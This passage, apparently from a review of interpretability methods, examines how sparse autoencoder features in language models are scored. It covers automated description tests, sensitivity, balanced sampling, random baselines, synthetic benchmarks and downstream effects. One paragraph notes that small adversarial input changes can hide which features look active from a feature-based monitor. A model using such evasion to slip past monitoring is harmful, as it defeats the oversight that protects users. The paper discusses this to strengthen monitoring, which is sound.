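All three standards require knowing what a feature responds to. The 2023 standard explicitly requires a description. Deciding whether two features represent the same concept requires a description of each, and people who want to monitor or steer a model usually find the right feature by searching descriptions. A bad description can lead them to the wrong feature. In AxBench, features chosen by their descriptions detected concepts much less well than features chosen with labelled examples. A dictionary can have millions of features, so language models write nearly all the descriptions, and a language model acting as a judge then grades them. The meaning of a high grade depends on which texts the judge is given and what it has to predict about them.

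### Predicting the activation of every token

Bricken and colleagues had Claude describe features and test the descriptions, using a procedure from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 five excerpts on which a neuron was most active, with each token's activation rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and asked for a description. Using only the description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on every token in other excerpts. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, about 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher.

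A good simulation has to predict activation on the right token as well as in the right kind of text. Suppose a feature's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0. A prediction of 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 has a correlation of 1 with them, because correlation ignores overall scale. Moving the predicted peak one token later, to 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, lowers the correlation to −0.25.

Bills and colleagues tested descriptions either on random excerpts alone or on a mix of five random excerpts and five of the most strongly activating ones. The mix gives steadier scores but favours descriptions that fit the strongest examples.

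### Telling active passages from inactive ones

Simulation is expensive because the judge must process every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. They reason that a feature is inactive on almost all text, so knowing whether it is active matters more than knowing exactly how strongly. They estimate that grading 100,000 features with an open model costs about $600 to $700 using their methods, $3,600 using the cheaper form of simulation and $18,700 using the more expensive one.

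A language model writes a description of the feature from 40 passages of 32 tokens, in which the tokens that activate the feature are marked. In the detection test, a judge reads the description and five unmarked passages, then picks the passages that activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. For a feature described as "words related to American football positions", it would be correct to mark "tight end" but not "about" or "men", even in a passage about football coaches.

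On an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Random descriptions scored 0.51 on both, about the same as guessing. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions matched the features' activations. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

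Comparing the scores can reveal flaws in a description that are not apparent from a single high score. One feature scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. Its description, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", picks out the right words but is too vague about the sentences in which they activate the feature, and nearly any sentence contains such a verb. Another feature, described as responding to web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The judge could easily tell a marked web address from other marked text but could not predict which parts of the address would be active.

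### Ranking passages by strength

Detection and fuzzing don't distinguish between a barely active feature and a strongly active one. Zhang and Wang designed Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) to do so. They sort a feature's passages by activation strength and use the 20 strongest to write the description. They form high, middle and low groups from the rest, and the low group may include passages on which the feature is inactive. The judge reads the description and one passage from each group, without seeing the activation strengths, and ranks the three passages. A feature's score is the share of 20 such questions on which the judge ranks all three correctly. If the passages are shown in random order, a guess is right one time in six.

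To check that ranking measures something new, Zhang and Wang invented 80 features with known rules. For each, they wrote a correct description and a false one that swapped the strongly and moderately activating contexts. Ranking gave the correct description a higher score for all 80 features. Predicting activation strength on a scale did so for 67. Methods based on active-or-inactive judgements did so for at most 22, as expected, since the same passages are active under both descriptions.

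They then applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs, separating features by dominance, a feature's average share of total activation strength. The judge ranked 61.8% of questions perfectly for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the others. The 2.3-percentage-point difference is less than half a question out of 20. It is very unlikely to be due to chance across so many SAEs, but the most dominant features scored lower in only 65% of them.

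The gap also depends on the type of SAE. It was 5.9 points for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens, and 1.1 points for ordinary ReLU SAEs. For JumpReLU SAEs and for gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, the dominant features did slightly but not significantly better than the others. Dominant features also did 2.7 points better in the SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2. Zhang and Wang suspect that their gated and JumpReLU SAEs had too many features active at once for dominance to mean much.

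The choice of language models also makes a large difference. On six SAEs, Zhang and Wang tried two models for writing descriptions and two for judging them. The dominant features did worse in all four combinations, but the average gap ranged from 3 to 19 points. In a separate test on 28 SAEs, allowing longer descriptions barely changed the gap. To check the effect without a language model, they trained 105 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts. In 71 of them, the dominant features matched single concepts significantly less cleanly. The effect is therefore probably real in many SAEs, but its measured size depends as much on the test as on the features.

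DAME had shown gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points on features from two SAEs, but the gap disappeared on the same features when the judge only had to say whether marked tokens were active. Zhang and Wang see this as a weakness of yes-or-no tests, and they may be right. But the dominant features could also be as easy to recognise as the others, with only their strength of activation harder to judge. For example, the Arabic-script feature from the 2023 study varies in strength within Arabic text, so the description "Arabic script" alone would get a poor ranking score even though the feature has one clear subject.

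A description can also score well by listing several unrelated subjects. If a feature responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" predicts its activations very well. A high score therefore shows that someone can state when the feature is active, which is all the 2023 standard requires. The feature may still not represent one concept. Zhang and Wang told the model that wrote the descriptions to use at most 15 words, partly to discourage such lists, but the descriptions still averaged about 23 words.

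### Descriptions based on the strongest examples

The easiest way to find out what a feature responds to is to read the passages that activate it most, but this can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows this for neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a neuron often seemed to share one simple concept, but the top sentences from a different collection of texts could suggest another. Each collection covers only a narrow range of English sentences, so its strongest examples can look more uniform than the neuron's behaviour is.

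SAE features have a similar problem within a single collection. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions of more than 500 features, some based only on the strongest examples and others on examples from the whole range of activations. They tested each description on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, with ten active passages from each tenth of the feature's activations. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the weakly active ones.

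Judging by its strongest examples, one of these features seemed to represent a buffer, "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". That description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths also included "buff" and "Buffy", the name of a television character. A description that mentioned these words scored 0.95 and 0.93. The narrower description attributes an abstract idea to a feature that may depend partly on spelling, and a test using only the strongest passages would not have shown the difference.

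Sampling examples from the whole activation range, rather than only the strongest, gives descriptions that score higher on average, but it can hide a real pattern. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. Examples from the whole range led to a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. Whether the weak activations matter depends partly on how much they affect the model, which none of these tests measures.

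A narrow description is more misleading when the text is in several languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, close to those of Paulo and colleagues. The descriptions had higher precision than recall. They mainly reflected the strongest examples, which came from one or a few languages, and missed weaker activations. A reader could therefore think a feature is specific to one language when it is also active in others.

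### Features that miss their own concept

The tests described so far start from passages on which a feature is known to be active or inactive. They seldom show whether the feature responds to every passage that fits its description. In detection, an inactive passage that fits the description counts as an error, but such passages may be too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose a feature described as "mentions of watermelon" responds to only half of such mentions, and one passage in 10,000 mentions watermelon. A hundred random inactive passages will almost never include a mention that the feature missed, so the description can score perfectly.

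Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, look directly for cases that a feature misses. They collect 15 short snippets that activate the feature, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. They don't give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the feature, so a wrong description can't cause a low score. In early trials, adding a description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, and they think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

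The test began with 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Only 2,061 were common enough to test and still active when the passages were cut down to snippets. Most of these were highly sensitive. Of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth and 8 that responded to none. A feature that scores well therefore usually responds to similar text, but the exceptions can't be identified from the score alone. Across all the tested features, the correlation between interpretability score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

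A feature might fail the test because the language model wrote unsuitable texts. Tian and colleagues checked this by having people compare texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. Unsuitable texts therefore probably explain few of the failures, though the sample is small and one of the researchers helped with the ratings. They may explain some of the most extreme failures. In three of the eight cases with no response at all, the new texts tended to begin with the words that should have activated the feature, so the model had no earlier context.

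Even if human raters judge the match perfect, that doesn't prove the feature is faulty. The feature may depend on a condition that neither the raters nor the language model noticed in 15 snippets. Absorption is one known cause. Whether or not the feature is faulty, a person who has studied the examples can't reliably predict when it will be active, so it doesn't meet the 2023 condition on activations.

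Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. In Gemma Scope, it fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. At a given size, SAEs with more active features per token had higher sensitivity. Sensitivity also declined with size in all seven types of SAE in SAEBench, even Matryoshka SAEs. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features are active.

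The averages cover only the features that could be tested, and that share is smaller in larger dictionaries. Tian and colleagues excluded 51% of the features they examined in the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% in the largest. They note that these exclusions favour common features and those that need little context. In the SAEBench SAEs, excluding features that didn't respond reliably to their own shortened examples raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98.

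### Balanced tests and rare features

Most features are active on a tiny share of text, so testing descriptions on random text is nearly useless. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 99.99% of the time, whatever the description. A random sample may also contain no active cases. Paulo and colleagues therefore use equal numbers of active and inactive passages. This makes the scores informative, but they don't measure how accurate the judge would be on ordinary text.

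Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge recognises 90% of the tokens on which this feature is active and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on active and inactive tokens, is

$$\frac{0.90+0.95}{2}=0.925$$

In a test with 100 tokens of each kind, it would flag 90 active tokens and 5 inactive ones, so about 95% of its flags would be right. A million tokens of ordinary text contain 100 active tokens and 999,900 inactive ones. The judge now flags 90 of the active tokens and 49,995 of the others. The share of flagged tokens that are really active is

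$$\frac{90}{90+49{,}995}\approx 0.0018$$

or about 0.18%. The judge and the description are the same as before, and only the mixture of text has changed.

The description in this example has high specificity, as the 2023 standard defines it, because it fits 90% of the tokens on which the feature is active. But if the judge has applied the description correctly, sensitivity is only 0.18%, because the feature is inactive on nearly all the tokens that fit. This is compatible with the high sensitivities that Tian and colleagues measured, because their new texts imitate the examples in detail, while a short description usually fits a much wider range of text.

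Judging whole passages reduces the problem. If active tokens are scattered at random, about 0.3% of 32-token passages contain at least one. With the same error rates, about 5% of flagged passages would actually contain an active token, which is still far below what a balanced score suggests.

A small balanced test can't rule out the problem, even if the judge makes no mistakes on inactive text. For half of the flagged tokens in the example to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag only about 0.009% of inactive tokens. If it makes no errors on 100 inactive tokens, the usual 95% upper bound on its error rate is still about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.009% would take more than 30,000 inactive tokens without an error.

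How much this matters depends on the use. A balanced score is enough for comparing two dictionaries on the same test, or for understanding why a feature is active when it is already known to be, but not for finding every passage that activates a feature by searching for its description. The same difficulty explains why many of Bricken and colleagues' scores fell close to zero once they weighted their examples to match ordinary text.

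### Near misses and hostile inputs

Random inactive passages are also too easy a test. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" fits every active case, and random inactive text seldom contains the word, so the description looks accurate. A passage with "stop" in another phrase would show that the description is too broad.

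Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such near misses by taking passages that activate features with similar directions. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions couldn't distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. As dictionaries grow and broad features split into narrower ones, each feature has more close neighbours that its description must distinguish it from. Telling the feature's passages from random ones doesn't get harder, so scores can stay high while the descriptions fail to capture what makes each feature different.

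Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for small adversarial changes to a text that would alter which features an SAE shows as active. They found that tiny changes could often do this while hardly affecting the language model itself. Such changes can be very unlike ordinary text, so they don't make a description wrong for everyday analysis. But they matter a great deal for a monitor, because a person who wants to hide a harmful request chooses the input. Even if a description held for every natural passage, that would not show that the feature is hard to evade.

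### A test on diverse data

To meet the 2023 standard's requirement for diverse data, researchers should include passages that could prove the description wrong. They should write the description from one set of texts, settle its wording, and only then choose the test passages. Otherwise they can explain away each failure by adjusting the description, as with the buffer feature and "Buffy".

If the narrower description of that feature, "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another", is right, the feature should be active on texts about chemical buffers, buffer zones and buffers in computer memory, but not on "Buffy", "buffet" or "buffalo", which share only letters with "buffer". It should also be active on texts that express the idea without the English word, such as one about leaving a cushion of spare time before a flight or a French one about a *zone tampon* (buffer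 zone). If the feature is active on "Buffy" but not on the French text, it probably follows spelling more than meaning. Each kind of passage needs a separate result, because an average could hide complete failure on one of them.

Ordinary text is also needed to show how often the description holds in practice. Researchers can sample tokens on which the feature is active, in proportion to how often each activation strength occurs, and check how many fit the description. This measures specificity without inactive text. To measure sensitivity, they can use keywords or a language model to search a large collection for passages that fit the description, then check how many activate the feature. The search must not use the feature's activations, or it will leave out passages that fit the description but don't activate the feature. Repeating both measurements on a collection from a different source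 would guard against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found.

If the feature will be used as a monitor, someone who knows its description should also try to write texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature.

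## Whether random features would pass the same tests

A high score is evidence for a dictionary only if a worse dictionary would usually score lower. Suppose 95% of dictionaries that match a model's features pass a test, but 90% of dictionaries with random features pass it too. Passing then multiplies the odds that a dictionary matches the model's features by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If only 10% of the random dictionaries passed, the factor would be 9.5.

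Researchers can randomize either the language model or part of the SAE. Training an ordinary SAE on a model with random weights shows how much of a score comes from the text and the network's design rather than from anything the model learned. Randomizing part of the SAE while keeping the trained model shows how much the score depends on the SAE's training. If the random version scores as well as the trained one in either comparison, the test is weak evidence, but the trained dictionary may still be good, since a good dictionary and a random one can both pass an easy test.

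### Models with random weights

When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on the shuffled version of their one-layer model, most of the features responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't interpret the others.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared SAEs trained on five versions of each model:

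- the ordinary trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

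The TopK SAEs had 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, and an L0 of 32. A Llama model described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and then performed the fuzzing test. On the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. Heap and colleagues got similar results on two of the models when they trained the SAEs on ten times as much text.

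The scores seem to come from features that recognise individual tokens. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, which an SAE can learn to recognise. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model has the word "trainers" in all its strongest examples. Another, from a model with random weights and trained embeddings, was described as responding to words about size, but its strongest examples all contain the word "small". Such features are easy to describe but show nothing about what a model has learned.

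Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy of the feature is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. High entropy alone isn't a good sign, because the control had high entropy throughout. But some features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both high entropy and a good interpretability score, whereas in the random models scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

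The two studies agree that random models mostly yield single-token features. They differ on whether automated scores reveal this, and Heap and colleagues point to model size as an explanation. They also found relatively low scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia model, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. A likely reason is that their dictionaries grew with the models, from about 33,000 features to about 262,000. Pythia has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, so the largest dictionaries could hold a feature for every token, while Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary had only 4,096 features. Heap and colleagues also used the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward through the network, while Bricken and colleagues decomposed MLP activations. Neither paper tests these explanations separately.

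The studies also tested different things. Bricken and colleagues found that Claude's guesses about downstream effects fell to chance on the shuffled model. Heap and colleagues' interpretability scores concern only when a feature is active. Heap and colleagues point out that loss recovered doesn't help here, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the reconstruction.

An SAE trained on a random network may even be describing it correctly. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x=Dz$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, a sum of the same few components along new directions. Text is sparse in this sense, since most words and topics are absent from most passages. In toy experiments, a random two-layer network also made its inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of chess-playing transformers, in which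 SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts need not be sparse in the input, so the model has to compute them.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised the dictionary. They trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 features respectively, and compared them with three baselines:

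- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions are random and never change. Training can still adjust the detectors, which determine when each feature is active.
- **Frozen encoder.** The detectors are random and never change. Training can still adjust each feature's threshold and its direction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The detectors are free.

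The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one or five features, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing is the combined RAVEL score.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
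| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In their introduction, Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These scores come from the best baseline on each measure, and no single baseline does as well as the list suggests. The reconstruction and editing scores come from the soft-frozen SAE, but the probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which has an explained variance of only 0.57 and scores far below the trained SAE on editing.

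Even the frozen decoder isn't completely random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. Its directions therefore tend to lie along those in which activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly instead, explained variance was 0.43.

The interpretability scores come from a test much like detection. GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen features per SAE, then tried to separate 50 passages that activate each feature from 50 that don't. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.88, and the trained one averaged 0.90. Some of the frozen features seemed to represent abstract ideas, such as kindness and other good qualities in people. But with a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

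Interpretability scores and probing depend only on when a feature is active. Freezing the decoder leaves the detectors free to learn, so a good score there doesn't show that random activation patterns are interpretable. The frozen-encoder baseline tests this, and it did clearly worse. Surprisingly, random detectors still gave some readable features. This is plausibly because a trained model places related texts near each other, so the texts furthest along a random direction often have something in common. Such a feature would reflect something the model learned, without being a unit that the model uses.

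The editing results also need care because an intervention that does nothing would still score about 0.5, since half of the score is for leaving the other facts alone. Every BatchTopK SAE in the comparison, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on layer 19 of Gemma and between 0.48 and 0.53 on Llama. These ties are little evidence about random features, because the trained SAEs could barely edit anything. The informative case is layer 12 of Gemma, where the soft-frozen SAE did match the trained one.

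Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the gaps were statistically significant, using two types of SAE, three layers and five baseline variants. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing. A few of the baselines evidently failed to train, which makes some of these wins easy. But each SAE had only three training runs, so a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

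The pattern isn't limited to one type of SAE, since TopK's frozen versions also stayed competitive on Gemma. For CLIP, a model that relates images to text, Korznikov and colleagues compared the images that activate features of trained SAEs and of SAEs with random weights. Some trained features on two of the four layers looked clearer than the random ones, but many on the other two were just as hard to interpret. They present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

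### How random a soft-frozen direction is

The soft-frozen SAE provides the closest matches, so much depends on whether it counts as random. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine of exactly 0.8 with its random start $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is a direction perpendicular to $r$. The coefficient is 0.6 because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Training chooses $u$ freely, so over a third of the squared length of $d$ can be learned.

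This is a lot in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. If a model has a true feature $t$, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. A soft-frozen direction can reach about 0.6 if $u$ is close to $t$.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that a soft-frozen SAE can't align with the model's features except by luck. The calculation rules out an exact match, but an SAE with a direction at a cosine of 0.6 to a feature has still learned a great deal about that feature. Its unconstrained detectors could in principle recognise the feature perfectly.

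Their results with tighter limits show how much the learned part contributes. The table again covers BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, and its last row gives the results for a frozen decoder whose directions were drawn uniformly at random.

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Largest possible learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
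| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Allowing a learned part of 0.31 raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. Small learned parts can have a large effect because they add up. If 160 features are active with equal strength, their random parts mostly cancel because they point in unrelated directions, and their sum has length about $0.95\times\sqrt{160}\approx 12$. If the learned parts all pointed the same way, their sum would have length $0.31\times 160\approx 50$. Real features wouldn't align so completely, but the example shows how a dictionary whose individual directions look almost random can behave quite differently when many features are active together.

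Korznikov and colleagues suggest a related hypothesis, which they call lazy training, that SAEs achieve most of their reconstruction through small adjustments to random directions, though they don't claim to have confirmed this mechanism. After 5% of the training steps for one SAE, explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with a final 0.86, while most directions had hardly moved.

The soft-frozen comparison is therefore good evidence that the editing score is insensitive to the exact direction of each feature, which is a problem for anyone who assigns meaning to single directions. But the comparison doesn't show that random features pass the tests. Single-feature probing hardly depends on the directions, since its score in the last row is no lower than in the three rows above it.

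### Tests with known features

On synthetic data, researchers can check directly whether an SAE finds the true features. When Korznikov and colleagues did this with features of unequal frequency, three of the four types of SAE missed over 90% of the features, though they reconstructed the data fairly well. The features in that test were independent of one another, which real ones surely aren't.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test in *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a few of them common and many rare. Two-thirds of the features form trees, where a feature can be present only if its parent is. For example, "golden retriever" requires "dog". Features with the same parent exclude each other, and some features tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a language model always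 has more features than a real SAE. Every activation is still a sparse sum of fixed directions, which is the structure SAEs are built on, so poor results can't be explained by features being represented in some other way.

They treated each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembles and computed F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of the detector's activations on which the true feature is present). The best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, reached about 0.88. Supervised linear probes averaged 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Raising L0 improved sensitivity but lowered precision.

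Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time and subtract each one before choosing the next, had the highest explained variance but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, which increases the interference between them, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features even less well. The SAEs had apparently learned to exploit the interference to improve reconstruction.

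Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of SAE on the same benchmark. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest learned direction was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. None of these is close to 1, but all four SAEs had clearly learned something about the features. A random dictionary would score roughly 0.15, judging by the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest neighbour, since the true features are themselves nearly random directions.

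The two groups' results differ on Matryoshka SAEs, which came last in one study and first in the other. The groups used different measures of recovery and different training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK. Either study's ranking of SAE types may well depend on such choices. Both studies found a gap between reconstruction and recovery.

### What margin would count as evidence

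A trained SAE should beat a random baseline by more than the score varies by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured this variation by scoring the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. Two single scores must differ by about 0.035 in single-feature probing, 0.016 in automated interpretability and 0.004 in RAVEL's combined score for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by 0.029 in single-feature probing, so chance could explain the gap.

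These thresholds are minimums because they leave out differences between training runs. The trained SAE's editing score on layer 12 had a standard deviation of 0.049 across Korznikov and colleagues' three runs, more than ten times Chanin's threshold for RAVEL. A convincing comparison needs several training runs of both the SAE and the baseline.

Beating a random baseline means little if a test can't also separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones. Chanin built a perfect dictionary for SynthSAEBench from the true features, and it scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs on a synthetic version of the spurious correlation removal test. Scores on a second test, targeted probe perturbation, had essentially no correlation with feature recovery at the test's standard setting. In a third test, probing with 16 features, nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting single features, although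 their dictionaries differed widely in how well they matched the true features. These results also weaken the evidence from Matryoshka's lead in SAEBench, because two of the five measures behind that lead were spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

The right baseline depends on the claim:

| Claim about the trained SAE | Baseline it should beat |
|---|---|
| Its features reflect what the model learned | The same kind of SAE on a model with random weights and trained embeddings |
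| It has learned when each feature should be active | Frozen encoder |
| Its directions are better than random ones | Frozen decoder, with the covariance of real activations |
| The exact direction of each feature matters | Soft-frozen decoder |

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new type of SAE, on the same data and with several seeds, and comparing them with the SAE on each measure separately. They don't specify how large the gap should be. One reasonable way to judge it is by the share of the baseline's errors that the trained SAE removes, because a few points of accuracy mean more near the top of the scale. With a single feature on layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE was wrong 27.9% of the time and the frozen-decoder baseline 30.8%, a reduction of under a tenth. With five features, the error rates were 15.1% and 20.3%, a reduction of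 about a quarter, and the gap was about three times its standard error. With five features on layer 19, the trained SAE was wrong 10.0% of the time and the best baseline 17.1%, a reduction of about 40%.

Korznikov and colleagues describe these five-feature gaps as marginal, but they are the best evidence in the probing results that training helps. They support claims about small groups of features more than claims about single features, which is a weakness because users mostly label and steer features one at a time. For single features, a harder test might better separate trained SAEs from random baselines. The interpretability scores of 0.88 and 0.90 come from distinguishing passages that activate a feature from random passages that don't. Testing with inactive passages that closely resemble the active ones would show whether the descriptions of trained features are more exact.

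## Whether a feature's activation conditions predict its downstream effects

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues required that a feature's downstream effects be interpretable and agree with the description of when it activates. This was fairly easy to check in their one-layer model, because a feature pushed the logits in nearly the same direction wherever it was active. Most features researchers now study come from the middle of models with dozens of layers, where a feature's effect depends on how later layers process it.

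### What later layers do to an effect

Ablating a feature always shifts the activation along the same direction, $d_i$, but the downstream effect can depend on the rest of the text. Suppose a neuron in a later layer outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(f+g-3)$, where $f$ and $g$ are the strengths of two features, and $f=2$. If $g=0$, the neuron outputs 0 with or without the first feature, so removing it changes nothing. If $g=3$, removing the first feature lowers the neuron's output from 2 to 0. A researcher who tested only texts without the second feature would miss this effect. Attention also makes effects harder to find because it moves information between tokens, so a feature on one token can influence predictions many tokens later.

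Other features can also make up for a missing one. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". An SAE trained on a late layer had features that responded strongly when one particular name was the right answer. Ablating such a feature weakened the model's preference for that name, as expected, but only by 0.7 logits. The model preferred the right name by 3.73 logits on average, so its answer usually stayed the same. Even with fifteen of these features ablated together, the model was right on 98% of prompts.

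The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the remainder probably still contained enough information about the names for the model to give the same answer. The experiment can't show whether later layers compensated for the lost information or the information was redundant from the start. In either case, an unchanged answer is poor evidence that a feature has no effect.

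Munigety also tried unfamiliar content words, new names and rephrased prompts. The features' effects weakened substantially, even where the features activated in the same pattern as before. Among the name features, those that responded more exclusively to one name tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56). This is one task on one small model, but it shows that a description of when a feature activates can remain accurate on new text while the feature's effect weakens.

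### Direct effects, removal and addition

Researchers measure three different things when they speak of a feature's effect. The direct effect comes from multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights, as if no layers came in between:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the final rescaling step and $W_U$ turns the result into logits. This generalises the logit weights of the one-layer model. It takes almost no compute and gives one list of promoted tokens for all texts, but it leaves out the feature's effects through later layers.

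Removing a feature where it is active measures what it contributes in ordinary use, including its influence on later layers. The result applies to one text at a time and underestimates the feature's contribution if other features compensate. Adding a feature where it is inactive measures what its direction can cause. This is closest to what people want from steering, but it can put the model in a state that no real text would produce. A feature that helps the model copy an earlier word might have a large effect when removed and none when added to a text with nothing to copy.

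These measurements can disagree for a single feature. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that responds to the word "primary". Its direct effect is to promote various spellings of that word. When they added the feature at moderate strength while the model was continuing "She saw a", the model wrote a sentence about a teacher, which they count as no effect. At high strength, the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

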